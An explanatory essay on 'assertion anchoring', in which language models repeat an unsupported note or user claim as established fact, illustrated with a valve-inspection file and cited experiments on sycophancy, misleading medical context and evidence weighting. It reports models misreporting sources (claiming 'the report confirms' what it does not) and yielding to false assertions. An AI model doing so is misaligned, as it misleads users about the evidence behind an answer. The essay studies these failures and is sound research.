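# Why language models treat an assertion as fact when a document leaves the question open

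## What is the error, and when is relying on an assertion reasonable?

A language model answering questions about a document sometimes repeats a claim as established fact when the document leaves the question open and the only support for the claim is that somebody wrote it down. "Assertion anchoring" is a descriptive name for this error.

Suppose an inspector writes in his report that a crew replaced a valve "after one of the two tests failed". The tests were a pressure test and a leak test, and he doesn't specify which one failed. Somebody has added a note to the inspection file: "The pressure test failed." A user gives a model both texts and asks which test failed. The model may answer "the pressure test", say that the report confirms that the pressure test failed, or say that the report does not specify the test and that an unverified note in the file names the pressure test.

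Only the reply that keeps the report and the note apart is right, because it lets the user judge. A user who knows the mechanic behind the note can decide how far to trust him, and one who doesn't can look for the test log. A model that answers only "the pressure test" makes that decision for the user without telling them. Answering "The report confirms it" is worse, because that is a false statement about the report and stays false whatever anyone later learns about the valve.

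The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question, documents, notes and any earlier conversation, in one sequence. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. It may well include how often pressure tests fail in general, but it cannot cover one particular valve. Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. An official report and a scribbled note can therefore appear side by side with little to distinguish them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Abstention means replying that the available material does not settle the question.

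The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, though linguists and philosophers disagree about much else. Here, an assertion is more narrowly a statement in the prompt that gives an answer and offers no evidence for it. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) make the same distinction in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, where they compare misleading sentences that invent a clinical finding in favour of a wrong answer with ones that merely name the wrong answer as correct. In the valve file, "the gauge dropped by half within a minute" would be evidence, true or false, because a reader could ask whether such a drop counts as a failure. If the file states only that "the pressure test failed", the reader has just the writer's word for it. An assertion's provenance is the identity of its writer,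 either actual or as presented in the prompt.

A model adopts an assertion when it gives the asserted answer as its own. Some models would name the pressure test even without the note, so experimenters compare replies with and without it. The adoption shift is how much the note raises the share of replies that name the pressure test. Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical questions each have a correct option, so a model that adopts a false assertion there is wrong. When a document leaves the question open, the asserted answer may be true, so it is less clear whether adopting it is an error.

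### How a document can leave a question open

A document is open when a correct reading of it does not determine the answer to the question asked. The valve report is open because the inspector, who presumably knew which test failed, worded it too vaguely to identify the test. If he had written only that the crew replaced the valve, the report would not mention a test at all, and the note would be the only basis for the question's premise that some test failed.

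Reports also contradict themselves. A summary on the first page may list the pressure test as failed while a later table lists it as passed. Sometimes the inspector refers to an appendix of test results that is missing from the file, or the scan is so poor that nobody can tell which of the two tests the inspector ticked.

What a good reply contains depends on these differences. If two entries conflict, the user needs to see both, and if the appendix is missing, the user needs to know that it exists. With RAG, the appendix may be in the collection even though the search retrieved other pages. "The report does not specify" would then be false, even if it accurately described the passages in the prompt, and a second search might answer the question.

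Most of these cases fit a category that fact-checkers already use, insufficient evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles and then checks them, sorts each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. A claim is refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts it, and insufficient if the evidence doesn't address it or addresses it only in part. The project includes this in the checking prompt as a hard rule with worked examples, on the ground that a naive judge otherwise treats "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X". Judged against the valve report, the note's claim is insufficient. So is the opposite claim that the leak test failed, which is easy to forget when a note supports only one of the two. The self-contradicting report is harder to classify because it contains one explicit statement for the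 claim and another against it, and none of the three verdicts quite describes that.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, counts more than refusals as abstention. When material is underspecified, a model can abstain by asking for clarification or by giving a statement that includes several perspectives. When material is ambiguous, it can also answer under each possible reading, as long as it acknowledges the ambiguity. A single answer with no disclaimer fails in both cases. By that standard, the careful reply about the valve is an abstention, even though it gives the name of the pressure test.

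A document can leave a question open and still make one answer more likely. If the inspector added that the crew fitted a new valve with a higher pressure rating, a failed pressure test would be more likely but not certain, and a good reply could mention that. Without that detail, the report favors neither answer, because the inspector might have written "one of the two tests failed" just as readily whichever test it was.

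### How far one note should move a belief

A reader should still take the note into account. People learn most of what they know from others, and a mechanic who was in the room is worth listening to. We can work out how much weight to give his word with Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence.

Let H stand for "the pressure test failed" and L for "the leak test failed". Before anyone reads the note the two are equally likely, so each has probability 0.5. The note-writer is right 80% of the time, whichever test failed: he writes "pressure test" with probability 0.8 if H is true and, by mistake, with probability 0.2 if L is true. Then

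P(H | note) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the writer tossed a coin, both 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.5, and the result is 0.5, so the note has changed nothing. The two notes look exactly alike on the page.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the same rule, written in terms of odds, as its benchmark for a rational receiver of outside evidence. If there are only two possible answers and a source is right with probability r, the log odds should shift by log(r / (1 − r)). This multiplies the odds by 4 at r = 0.8 and leaves them unchanged at r = 0.5. With more than two answers, the source has more ways to be wrong, so Kawada and Kellis add a term for how surprising its particular mistake would be. If an 80% reliable note picks one part out of ten, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine, it favours the named part over each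 rival by 36 to 1. The nine rivals together still hold a fifth of the probability, so a reader who began with no preference again gives the named part a probability of 0.8.

The reader's starting estimate also matters, and it should be counted only once. If leak tests fail three times as often as pressure tests, a reader starts with a probability of 0.25 for the pressure test, and the same 80% note raises it to about 0.57. A model can properly use parametric knowledge here, because knowing the general failure rates gives it a reason not to start from even odds.

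A note can also be right 80% of the time and still be uninformative. A note is informative when its writer would probably have written something else had the facts been different. Suppose a mechanic writes "pressure test" on every file out of habit, in a plant where pressure tests make up 80% of all failures. He is right 80% of the time, but his note is worthless because he would have written it whichever test had failed. A reader who knew the plant's figures would already have put the probability at 0.8 before opening the file.

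In practice the reader isn't told r. The note is unsigned, or the reader doesn't know the person who signed it. The reader can still estimate how likely the note is to be right by supposing that the writer either saw the test and cannot be wrong, or was guessing and had an even chance of being right. If the reader gives 60% to the first possibility and 40% to the second, the note is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as before. So the reader can reach the 80% in the example without having known the mechanic for long, but needs some reason to think that people who write notes in such files usually know what they are reporting.

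Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one needs such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two camps. Reductionism, which traces back at least to David Hume, holds that a hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. Non-reductionism, which traces back at least to Thomas Reid, gives hearers a presumptive right to believe what people tell them unless something counts against it. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to the hotel seems justified in following them, though he knows next to nothing about the stranger. The problem for non-reductionists is someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, with an entry in what looks like English about tigers eating the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the entry but still isn't justified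 in believing it. Hybrid views try to combine the strengths of both positions.

An unsigned note in a maintenance file is closer to the stranger's case than to the aliens', since people with access to such files mostly have something to do with the valve. A non-reductionist could reasonably let the reader believe the note, because the vague report doesn't count against it, though a report with a table listing the pressure test as passed would. But the reader would be believing it on the note-writer's word, and neither camp allows anyone to attribute it to the inspector.

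### What a copy adds

Now suppose the file contains the note twice, or a later summary repeats it. The second copy adds nothing, and Alvin Goldman gave the proof in a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts. As Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets it out, what matters is how probable the evidence is if H is true compared with how probable it is if H is false. For two agreeing voices X and Y that ratio is

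[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)].

If Y is a photocopy of X, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, so both right-hand factors are 1 and drop out. In the valve file, this leaves odds of 0.8 / 0.2, the same 4 to 1 as before, and the probability stays at 0.8 however many copies there are.

Goldman's result applies not only to photocopies but also to cases where Y only sometimes follows X. A supervisor who passes on 40% of the mechanic's correct notes and 40% of the wrong ones also adds nothing; Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add something, the supervisor must be more likely to agree when the mechanic is right than when he is wrong. He could do this by watching the test himself, or by checking the note against the log and being ready to strike it out. If he countersigns 90% of correct notes and 30% of wrong ones, his signature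 multiplies the odds that a note is correct by 3, raising the probability from 0.8 to about 0.92. If a second mechanic who is also right 80% of the time watched the test independently and agreed instead, the probability would rise to about 0.94.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that agreement can add weight even when it is not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. This hardly matters for a duplicated note, because a copying machine doesn't judge which notes deserve copying. It matters more for people, because a supervisor may show some skill in choosing whose notes to repeat, and then his agreement adds a little weight.

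In many real cases, agreeing reports are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. If three clerks each took down what the same foreman said over a bad telephone line, their agreement makes a mishearing unlikely but doesn't make a mistake by the foreman any less likely. If the clerks' errors are unrelated, the three reports count as three, and a reader who started from even odds would reach a probability of 0.86 that they are right. At a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the reports count as 1.70 independent reports and the probability is 0.74. At 0.6 they count as 1.27 and the probability is 0.69, and at full dependence they count as one and it is 0.65.

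Journalists use a two-source rule, which, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out, counts independent sources rather than the outlets that printed the story. The rule exists because the origin of a claim is easy to lose. Linzmayer and Elhadad mention a medical example, in which clinicians copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. Systems in which several models pass summaries to one another run the same risk. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how, after a few rounds of summarising, the agreement between reports can be easier to see than their common source, so that a connection one agent merely inferred comes back as a verified conclusion. There is some reason to expect repetition to mislead models, since *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact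 RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of diverse documents did.

### Moving too far, and misreporting what the document contains

By the Bayesian standard, "assertion anchoring" covers two mistakes. A model can give an assertion too much weight, either by treating it as certain when the note makes it only 80% likely, or by treating it as likely when it was a guess that didn't raise the probability. A model can also misreport how well the document supports the assertion, for example by replying that "the report confirms" something the inspector never wrote.

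The two errors often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose the person who wrote the note was guessing, and the model replies that the report doesn't specify which test failed but that it was very probably the pressure test, according to a note. The model describes the file accurately, but it is more confident than a guess justifies. Now suppose the note comes from the engineer who ran the tests and who is right about such things 99 times in 100. If the model replies "the report confirms that the pressure test failed", its belief is close to correct, but it has told the user that the report contains something it doesn't.

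Misreporting is therefore an error even when the answer is true, and the harm comes later, when people use the answer. Suppose a user has read the note and put the probability of its claim at 0.8. If a model then tells her that the report confirms the claim, she will treat the report as a second, better source. If she thinks inspectors are right 95% of the time, she multiplies odds of 4 by odds of 19 and arrives at nearly 99%. All of that increase comes from counting one note twice. If she then writes "confirmed by inspection" in her own records, the next reader can find the mistake only by going back to the original report.

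Scoring by accuracy cannot catch this error. An examiner who knows that the pressure test failed, and who marks only the final answer, will give full marks to "the report confirms it" even if the report leaves the question open. Catching the error requires grading what the reply states about the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that quietly depart from the text they were asked to work on, does this for the opposite fault.

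Its grading rubric has a separate category for summaries that keep the core claim but weaken its standing, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "suggests". Changing "a note claims" to "the report confirms" is the same kind of change in the other direction.

The bare reply "the pressure test" is harder to classify. It is fine as a best guess, and "the pressure test, going by a note in the file" would be a good answer if the user had asked which test *probably* failed. But as a flat statement, the bare reply overstates an 80% case and omits its source. Models seem to omit the basis for their answers often, even when there is no assertion to rely on. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions missing a necessary piece of context, so any direct answer had to assume something. Of 471 attempted answers, 27 (5.7%) stated the assumption or noted the gap before answering,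 and 52.0% of all attempted answers were wrong. Those prompts contained no note, so the result is only indirect evidence about assertion anchoring.

A model can also be too cautious. If it says only that "the report does not specify which test failed", it is accurate but leaves out the note, which may be 4-to-1 evidence about which test it was. Mentioning the note would help a user who wanted to know where to start looking.

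"Assertion anchoring" is not an established term, and researchers have mostly approached the problem from neighbouring topics such as misleading context and conflicts between a prompt and parametric knowledge. In psychology, "anchoring" refers to numerical judgments, where people who have just seen a number tend to give estimates too close to it. The valve note contains no number, and using the same word is not evidence that the mechanism is the same. The term does not cover confabulation, where the model makes up an answer that no text in the prompt asserts, or sycophancy, where it shifts towards an answer because the user believes it or wants to hear it.

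## How can it be told apart from confabulation and sycophancy?

A model that answers "the pressure test" may have taken the answer from the note, made it up, or gone along with a user who believes it. The reply can read the same in all three cases. To find out which, an experimenter changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes.

### The neighbouring errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it varies with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random part of a model's word choice. In their example, a model asked repeatedly about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right one and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude mistakes that a model repeats because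 its training data contained them.

It is hard to call an answer "wrong" when the document leaves the question open, since perhaps nobody knows which test failed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a description that fits better, in which the model answers without sufficient knowledge and its answers are arbitrary or contradict one another. For the valve file, though, a made-up answer counts as confabulation even if the model gives it every time.

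Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In data where people chose between two responses, they also found that people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Developers use such choices in post-training, so the training can reward agreement. But agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the model might have given the same answer to a user with different beliefs.

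In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained numerical anchoring as people starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though neither number was presented as a claim about African countries. Owusu and Feldman (2026) report in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that language models also shift their estimates after irrelevant numbers, but less so when they are confident.

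Finally, a model can override clear evidence by giving the asserted answer even though the document shows that answer is wrong. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models for this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, each with a confidence rating of very high, high, medium or low. The models had to pick the right rating while a simulated user argued for a wrong one.

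### What each error predicts

Suppose the valve report leaves the question open, the user has told the model that the pressure test failed, and the model answers "the pressure test". The table shows the reply to expect after each change if the model is making only one error. For numerical anchoring, the question asks for a pressure reading instead.

| Error | Remove the assertion | Reverse it | Move it from the user to a document | Make the document conclusive against it |
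|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion anchoring | Abstains | Names the leak test | Still names the pressure test | Names the test in the document |
| Confabulation | Still names a test | No consistent change | No consistent change | Names the test in the document |
| Sycophancy | Abstains | Names the leak test | Abstains | May side with either |
| Numerical anchoring | Estimate still leans towards the number if it stays in the file | Estimate leans towards the new number | Little change | Gives the reading in the document |
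| Overriding clear evidence (the document is conclusive from the start) | Names the test in the document | Names the test in the document, which the assertion now supports | Depends on why the model overrode the document | Still names the asserted test |

An experimenter can detect confabulation by removing the user's assertion. If the model still names the pressure test just as often, the assertion isn't the cause. To test for numerical anchoring, the experimenter removes the assertion but leaves its number in the file, perhaps as part of a serial number.

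Reversing the user's assertion helps rule out agreement by coincidence. A model may have learned that pressure tests fail more often, or may pick whichever test the report mentions first. If it still names the pressure test after the user says "the leak test failed", it isn't following the user's claim.

Attributing the assertion to someone else's note instead of to the user is the only change in the table that separates assertion anchoring from sycophancy. The wording and the position in the prompt should stay the same, so that only the attribution differs. If the user has expressed no view, a purely sycophantic model has no user opinion to agree with.

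The experimenter could make the document conclusive by adding a test log that lists the leak test as failed. A model that relied on the claim only because it had no better evidence should then follow the log. In published experiments, models only partly follow such evidence. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical questions along with a user's false claim. In half of the trials, they put the verified answer in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions at the head of the prompt. When the claim came with the question, the verified answer lowered the share of replies that sided with the user from 3.73% to 1.34%. When the user objected only after the model had answered correctly, it lowered the share from 7.80% to 6.30%.

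The climate experiment adds the supporting text in steps. When the user cited researchers who disagreed with the official rating, Mistral-7B picked the right rating for 4.3% of claims without any supporting text and 38.1% with a description of the evidence. It reached 58.6% once it also had the section on research gaps and the authors' explanation of their confidence, and that explanation comes close to stating the answer. Gemma-3-12B fell from 26.9% to 16.6% with the evidence and to 11.7% with the research gaps, and rose to 47.3% only when the explanation was added. These scores need care because a model that always answered "high" would get 53.9%. The user's messages also ended with a request to rate the claim accordingly, so a model that complied may have been following an instruction rather than accepting a claim.

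### Counting the replies

Real models rarely show one error in pure form, so the experimenter needs rates. Let A be the asserted answer and B its rival. Write A₀ for the share of replies that give A as established when the prompt contains no assertion, and A₁ for the share once it asserts A. Write N₀ and N₁ for the shares that abstain. Then

adoption shift = A₁ − A₀

loss of abstention = N₀ − N₁

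user–document gap = (A₁ with the user as source − A₀) − (A₁ with a document as source − A₀).

The baseline A₀ cancels in the gap, leaving the difference between the two values of A₁. A positive gap means the assertion has more effect when the user makes it.

In an invented example, an experimenter takes 100 documents that leave a question open and collects two replies to each, the first without an assertion and the second with one.

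| Invented example | Abstain | Say A | Say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| A asserted | 20 | 72 | 8 |

Adoption of the assertion rises from 15% to 72%, a shift of 57 points, while abstention falls from 70% to 20%, a loss of 50 points. The 7-point difference comes from replies that said B before the assertion was added. The 30 replies that named A or B when no assertion was present are the confabulation baseline.

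Published measures differ in whether they account for how a model answers before anyone states a belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) builds its set of sycophantic answers by first recording that answer, then counting changes from it rather than all agreement with the user. *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, tests how 22 models respond to a false claim by a self-declared expert. Its follow rate is the share of answers that match the claim. This can include answers that already matched it before the expert spoke, which the paper lists as a separate category, "reinforced error".

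A grader also has to count a reply as an abstention if it names the pressure test but attributes that answer to the note. Otherwise, a model that uses the note properly will appear to have accepted the note's claim as fact.

The same invented numbers show why a detector built for confabulation can miss an adopted assertion. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers scatter. Suppose the proportions above came from asking about a single file 100 times. Among the replies that name a test, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 72 to 8 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The assertion has made the answers more consistent, so they look less like confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

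Suppose that the 72 replies saying A came when a note in the file made the claim, and that 81 say A when the user makes the same claim in the question. With only 100 replies in each condition, this 9-point gap could easily be chance, so measuring it takes far more documents than detecting the 57-point shift.

### Do models follow users or documents?

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared the two sources in 27 models. They counted a Qwen3 model twice if it could answer either directly or after written reasoning. Their questions came from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

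Each question appeared in 13 variants. One had no assertion, and four had a single assertion, correct or wrong, from the user or a document. The other eight had one assertion from each source, in every combination of correct and wrong and in both orders. A user assertion might read "The answer is bank, I assume", and a document assertion might read "The answer is bank, documents say".

Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which models the log odds of a correct answer as a sum of influences:

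log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_P P + δ_U U + β_U (U × U⁺) + δ_D D + β_D (D × D⁺).

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model answers correctly without help. U is 1 if the user asserts an answer, and U⁺ is 1 if that answer is correct. D and D⁺ are defined the same way for the document. A wrong user assertion therefore changes the log odds by δ_U, and a correct one changes them by δ_U + β_U.

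Li and colleagues measure the user's influence as exp(δ_U + β_U), the factor by which a correct user assertion multiplies the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini on CommonsenseQA, this factor is about 12 for the user and about 18 for a document. The ratio of user to document influence is 0.66, and a ratio below 1 means the document has more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, with a mean of 0.895. It ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning to 1.55 for Llama3.1-70B before post-training, both on CommonsenseQA.

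This ratio measures only how much *correct* assertions help, because the effect of a wrong one (δ alone) does not enter it separately. Two other rates are more directly relevant to adopting a false claim. The resisting rate is how often a model keeps a correct answer when a source asserts a wrong one, and the accepting rate is how often it switches from a wrong answer to the correct one a source asserts. Depending on the dataset and the source, models on average resisted 31% to 41% of wrong assertions and accepted 78% to 90% of correct ones. In one comparison, they resisted 41% of the user's wrong assertions but only 31% of the document's. Between 66.7% and 96.3% of the models were what Li and colleagues call impressionable, meaning they accepted at least half of the correct assertions and resisted fewer than half of the wrong ones.

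Post-training increased documents' influence relative to users'. The average user-to-document ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. If models followed assertions only to please users, post-training should have raised the ratio, because developers reward replies that people like at that stage. Users' influence can still grow while the ratio falls. For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, post-training raised the user's factor from 10.0 to 12.5 but raised the document's more, from 7.8 to 11.4.

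The preference for documents is also fragile. In the plain wordings for CommonsenseQA, users "think", "suppose" or "assume" while documents "state" or "indicate", so some of the difference may come from the users' hedging. Hedging can't be the whole explanation, because on the mathematics problems the user says "I calculate" and the ratio is about the same. When Li and colleagues worked the assertion into a fuller sentence about the question, the ratio rose to 0.97 on CommonsenseQA and 0.99 on GSM8K, close to no preference. Models relied most on whichever assertion came right before the question, even when it was the user's.

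Even if a model showed no preference, that would count against a purely sycophantic explanation, which predicts that an assertion loses its effect when it doesn't come from the user. However, "documents say" still appears in the user's message, so the model may take it as a hint of what the user believes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) answer this objection with an experiment. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models) answered correctly, and had the user support one wrong option while a professor or another source supported a different one. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the option supported by the source that appeared more trustworthy more often than to the user's option, in many cases by a large margin.

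They also tested whether the model answers differently depending on who will see the answer. One prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and the other said that only a private grader would see it. Both said that only factual correctness counted. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, and separate checks tested whether the models understood who would receive the reply. This is good evidence that models aren't tailoring the answer to the listener when they answer. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, since training that rewarded agreement could leave a habit of going along with any claim, even when the user won't see the answer.

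Users do have some effect of their own. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed friend or another person without credentials. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs. The warm models also made 6.8 points more errors when the questions included no false belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to the user's belief.

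A model's user–document gap can be small even when it readily follows both. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to an answer endorsed by either the user or a source described as trustworthy. The endorsed answer was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the rest. Claude Opus 5 switched in 21% of cases when the user endorsed the answer and 27% when the source did. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The difference between the two models is much larger than the difference between user and source.

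### Borderline cases

A user may make an assertion about the document, such as "The report says the pressure test failed. What should the crew check next?" If the model accepts this, it may be deferring to the user or to what it takes to be the report. Shapira and colleagues tested a similar case. They compared an answer returned by a lookup tool with a user's statement that the tool had returned it. For most models, the user's statement had nearly as much effect as the real result, which suggests that the supposed evidence matters more than who reports it. Accepting the claim about the pressure test is a worse failure, though, because the report is in the prompt and the model could have checked it.

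*SWAY* (2026), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, cites controlled experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements instead of asking questions, and when users wrote in the first person. An experimenter who changes "I think the report says" to "a colleague's note says" should therefore keep both versions as statements.

In a chat, the user supplies nearly everything in the prompt. But a user who pastes in a maintenance file doesn't necessarily agree with the note in it, so it makes sense to treat the user as the source of a claim only when the user endorses it.

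The user may also be the best witness available. If she writes, "I ran the tests, and the pressure test failed", her word is good evidence, and a model that relies on it isn't being sycophantic. The model should still attribute the result to her and not to the report.

Existing tests often don't make these distinctions. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, has simulated users say "I was taught that", "Most sources indicate that" or "The answer is", followed by the wrong answer. The first phrase describes the user's background, the second appeals to other sources, and the third has no attribution. A single sycophancy score for all three can't show whether a model is deferring to the user or would accept any claim in the prompt.

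Confabulation can also lead a model to treat an assertion as fact later in the same conversation. If a model makes up "the pressure test" in its first reply, that reply becomes part of the prompt for the next question. When the model later treats the test as established, it is relying on its own assertion. Deleting the first reply and asking the later question again would reveal this.

### What published experiments can observe

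Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer and make the model choose an option. Li and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues accept only a letter as an answer. Koneru and colleagues calculate the probability of each of four ratings, so even a model that would otherwise say "the text doesn't settle it" gets a rating. Çelebi and colleagues sort replies into eight categories by whether the answer was correct at first, whether it changed and whether it matched the expert's claim. No category covers abstaining, and their main test offers only the listed options.

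Suppose the models in the invented example had to choose A or B. If the 70 replies that abstained without an assertion split evenly, the totals would be 50 for A and 50 for B. If the 20 that abstained when A was asserted also split evenly, the total for A would be 82. The adoption shift would shrink from 57 points to 32, and the results would no longer show that the assertion reduced abstention.

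A forced choice also changes what counts as a mistake. If a model must name one of the two tests and its only clue is a note that is more likely right than wrong, the note's answer is the best choice. But if the model is free to abstain, presenting that answer as established is an error.

Known answers cause a different problem. When a model can answer a question correctly unaided, its parametric knowledge makes it less likely to accept a false assertion. Models have no such knowledge about the valve file, so they might adopt more assertions there. But the report's vague wording might also prompt some of them to abstain, and rates from quiz questions can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

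Free text alone doesn't solve this. Ping and colleagues let models write full replies but exclude refusals from their analysis. That is reasonable for medical questions with a verified answer, but when a document leaves the question open, excluding refusals would remove many of the correct replies.

The table below lists which changes each experiment makes and whether it can record an abstention.

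| Experiment | Removes the assertion | Reverses it | Moves it from the user to another source | Adds a conclusive document | Records abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Partly, by asserting the correct answer or a wrong one | Yes | No | No, letter only |
| Shapira and colleagues | Yes | Partly, by swapping which wrong option each source supports | Yes | No | No, letter only |
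| Koneru and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, in steps | No, four ratings |
| Ping and colleagues | Yes, when the user objects after a first answer | No | No | Yes, as a verified answer | No, excludes refusals |
| Çelebi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No category for it |

Together, these five experiments make every change in the diagnostic test, but they use questions with known answers. None measures how often adding an assertion changes a model's answer from "the report doesn't specify" to a definite one.

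## How often do models adopt an assertion without evidence, and do they say so?

The most detailed figures on adoption come from medical exam questions. Because these have known answers, the results bear only indirectly on open documents.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing medical datasets. For each wrong option, a language model wrote a sentence of false medical information supporting it. One such sentence states that metoprolol is the right drug in a heart attack whenever the systolic blood pressure stays above 90. The false information reverses a relationship, shifts a numerical threshold, misreads a symptom, adds an irrelevant detail or invents an exception to the usual treatment. It is presented as plain fact, as the patient's own belief, or as the word of an authority such as a guideline or a senior doctor.

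With nothing added to the prompt, seven models, four of them tested at two reasoning settings each, answered an average of 71.1% of the questions correctly. Adding one misleading sentence lowered that to 38.0% and overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been right. In 45.4% of cases the model switched to the option that the sentence supported, so most of the new errors came from accepting the claim and few from general confusion. When the prompt instead held a sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer, average accuracy was 70.5%, although models still abandoned 18.7% of their right answers. A lone note in the valve file resembles the first version, where nothing in the prompt contradicted the added sentence.

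More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the share of overturned answers. At a higher reasoning setting, the share fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Zhou and colleagues also had a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers check 89 of the questions. The panel judged that the original answer was still best for 84% of them and that the added claim was clearly false for 73%, so accepting one of the other claims wasn't necessarily careless. Of the replies it read, the panel rated 38% as wrong, reliant on the false claim and potentially very harmful. The 38% can't be the rate for all replies, because 84% of the sampled replies were wrong, a higher share than any of the three sampled models got wrong in the full test.

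### Invented evidence and bare assertions

For 8,627 of these questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad paired the false claim with an assertion that gives the same wrong option but has no medical content. For example, in a question about the liver, the false claim is that a particular segment belongs to the left duct system, and the matching assertion is "The correct answer is D." If the false claim cites a guideline or the patient, the assertion does too.

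Each question appeared in five versions. One had nothing added, and the other four each had one sentence added after the list of options: a false claim for a wrong option, a bare assertion of that wrong option, a true claim for the right option, or a bare assertion of the right option. Everything else stayed the same.

Three models answered every version once, for 129,405 answers in total. GPT-5.4 is a commercial OpenAI model whose reasoning is hidden. The other two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a much smaller DeepSeek model called R1-14B, have a visible reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The table gives the results for the false versions.

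| Model | Chose the targeted wrong option: nothing added | After invented evidence | After a bare assertion | Answered correctly: nothing added | After invented evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 47.4% | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 66.4% | 42.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 78.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |

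All three models chose the wrong option more often when the sentence merely named it than when the sentence gave an invented medical reason for it. The adoption shift was 61 points without the reason and 51 with it for R1-14B, 54 and 35 for gpt-oss-120b, and 43 and 16 for GPT-5.4.

The models also switched on questions they had answered correctly without the assertion. Among the questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with nothing added, the bare assertion moved 43.5% to the named wrong option. A few switches would happen by chance, so Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how many by repeatedly asking R1-14B 444 questions it had first answered correctly. The model chose the targeted wrong option 5.2% of the time with nothing added and 86.0% of the time with the bare assertion.

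The models followed true statements even more often. After a true claim or a true assertion, each model chose the right option more than 88% of the time, which for R1-14B is nearly double its score without either.

### Whose word the models take

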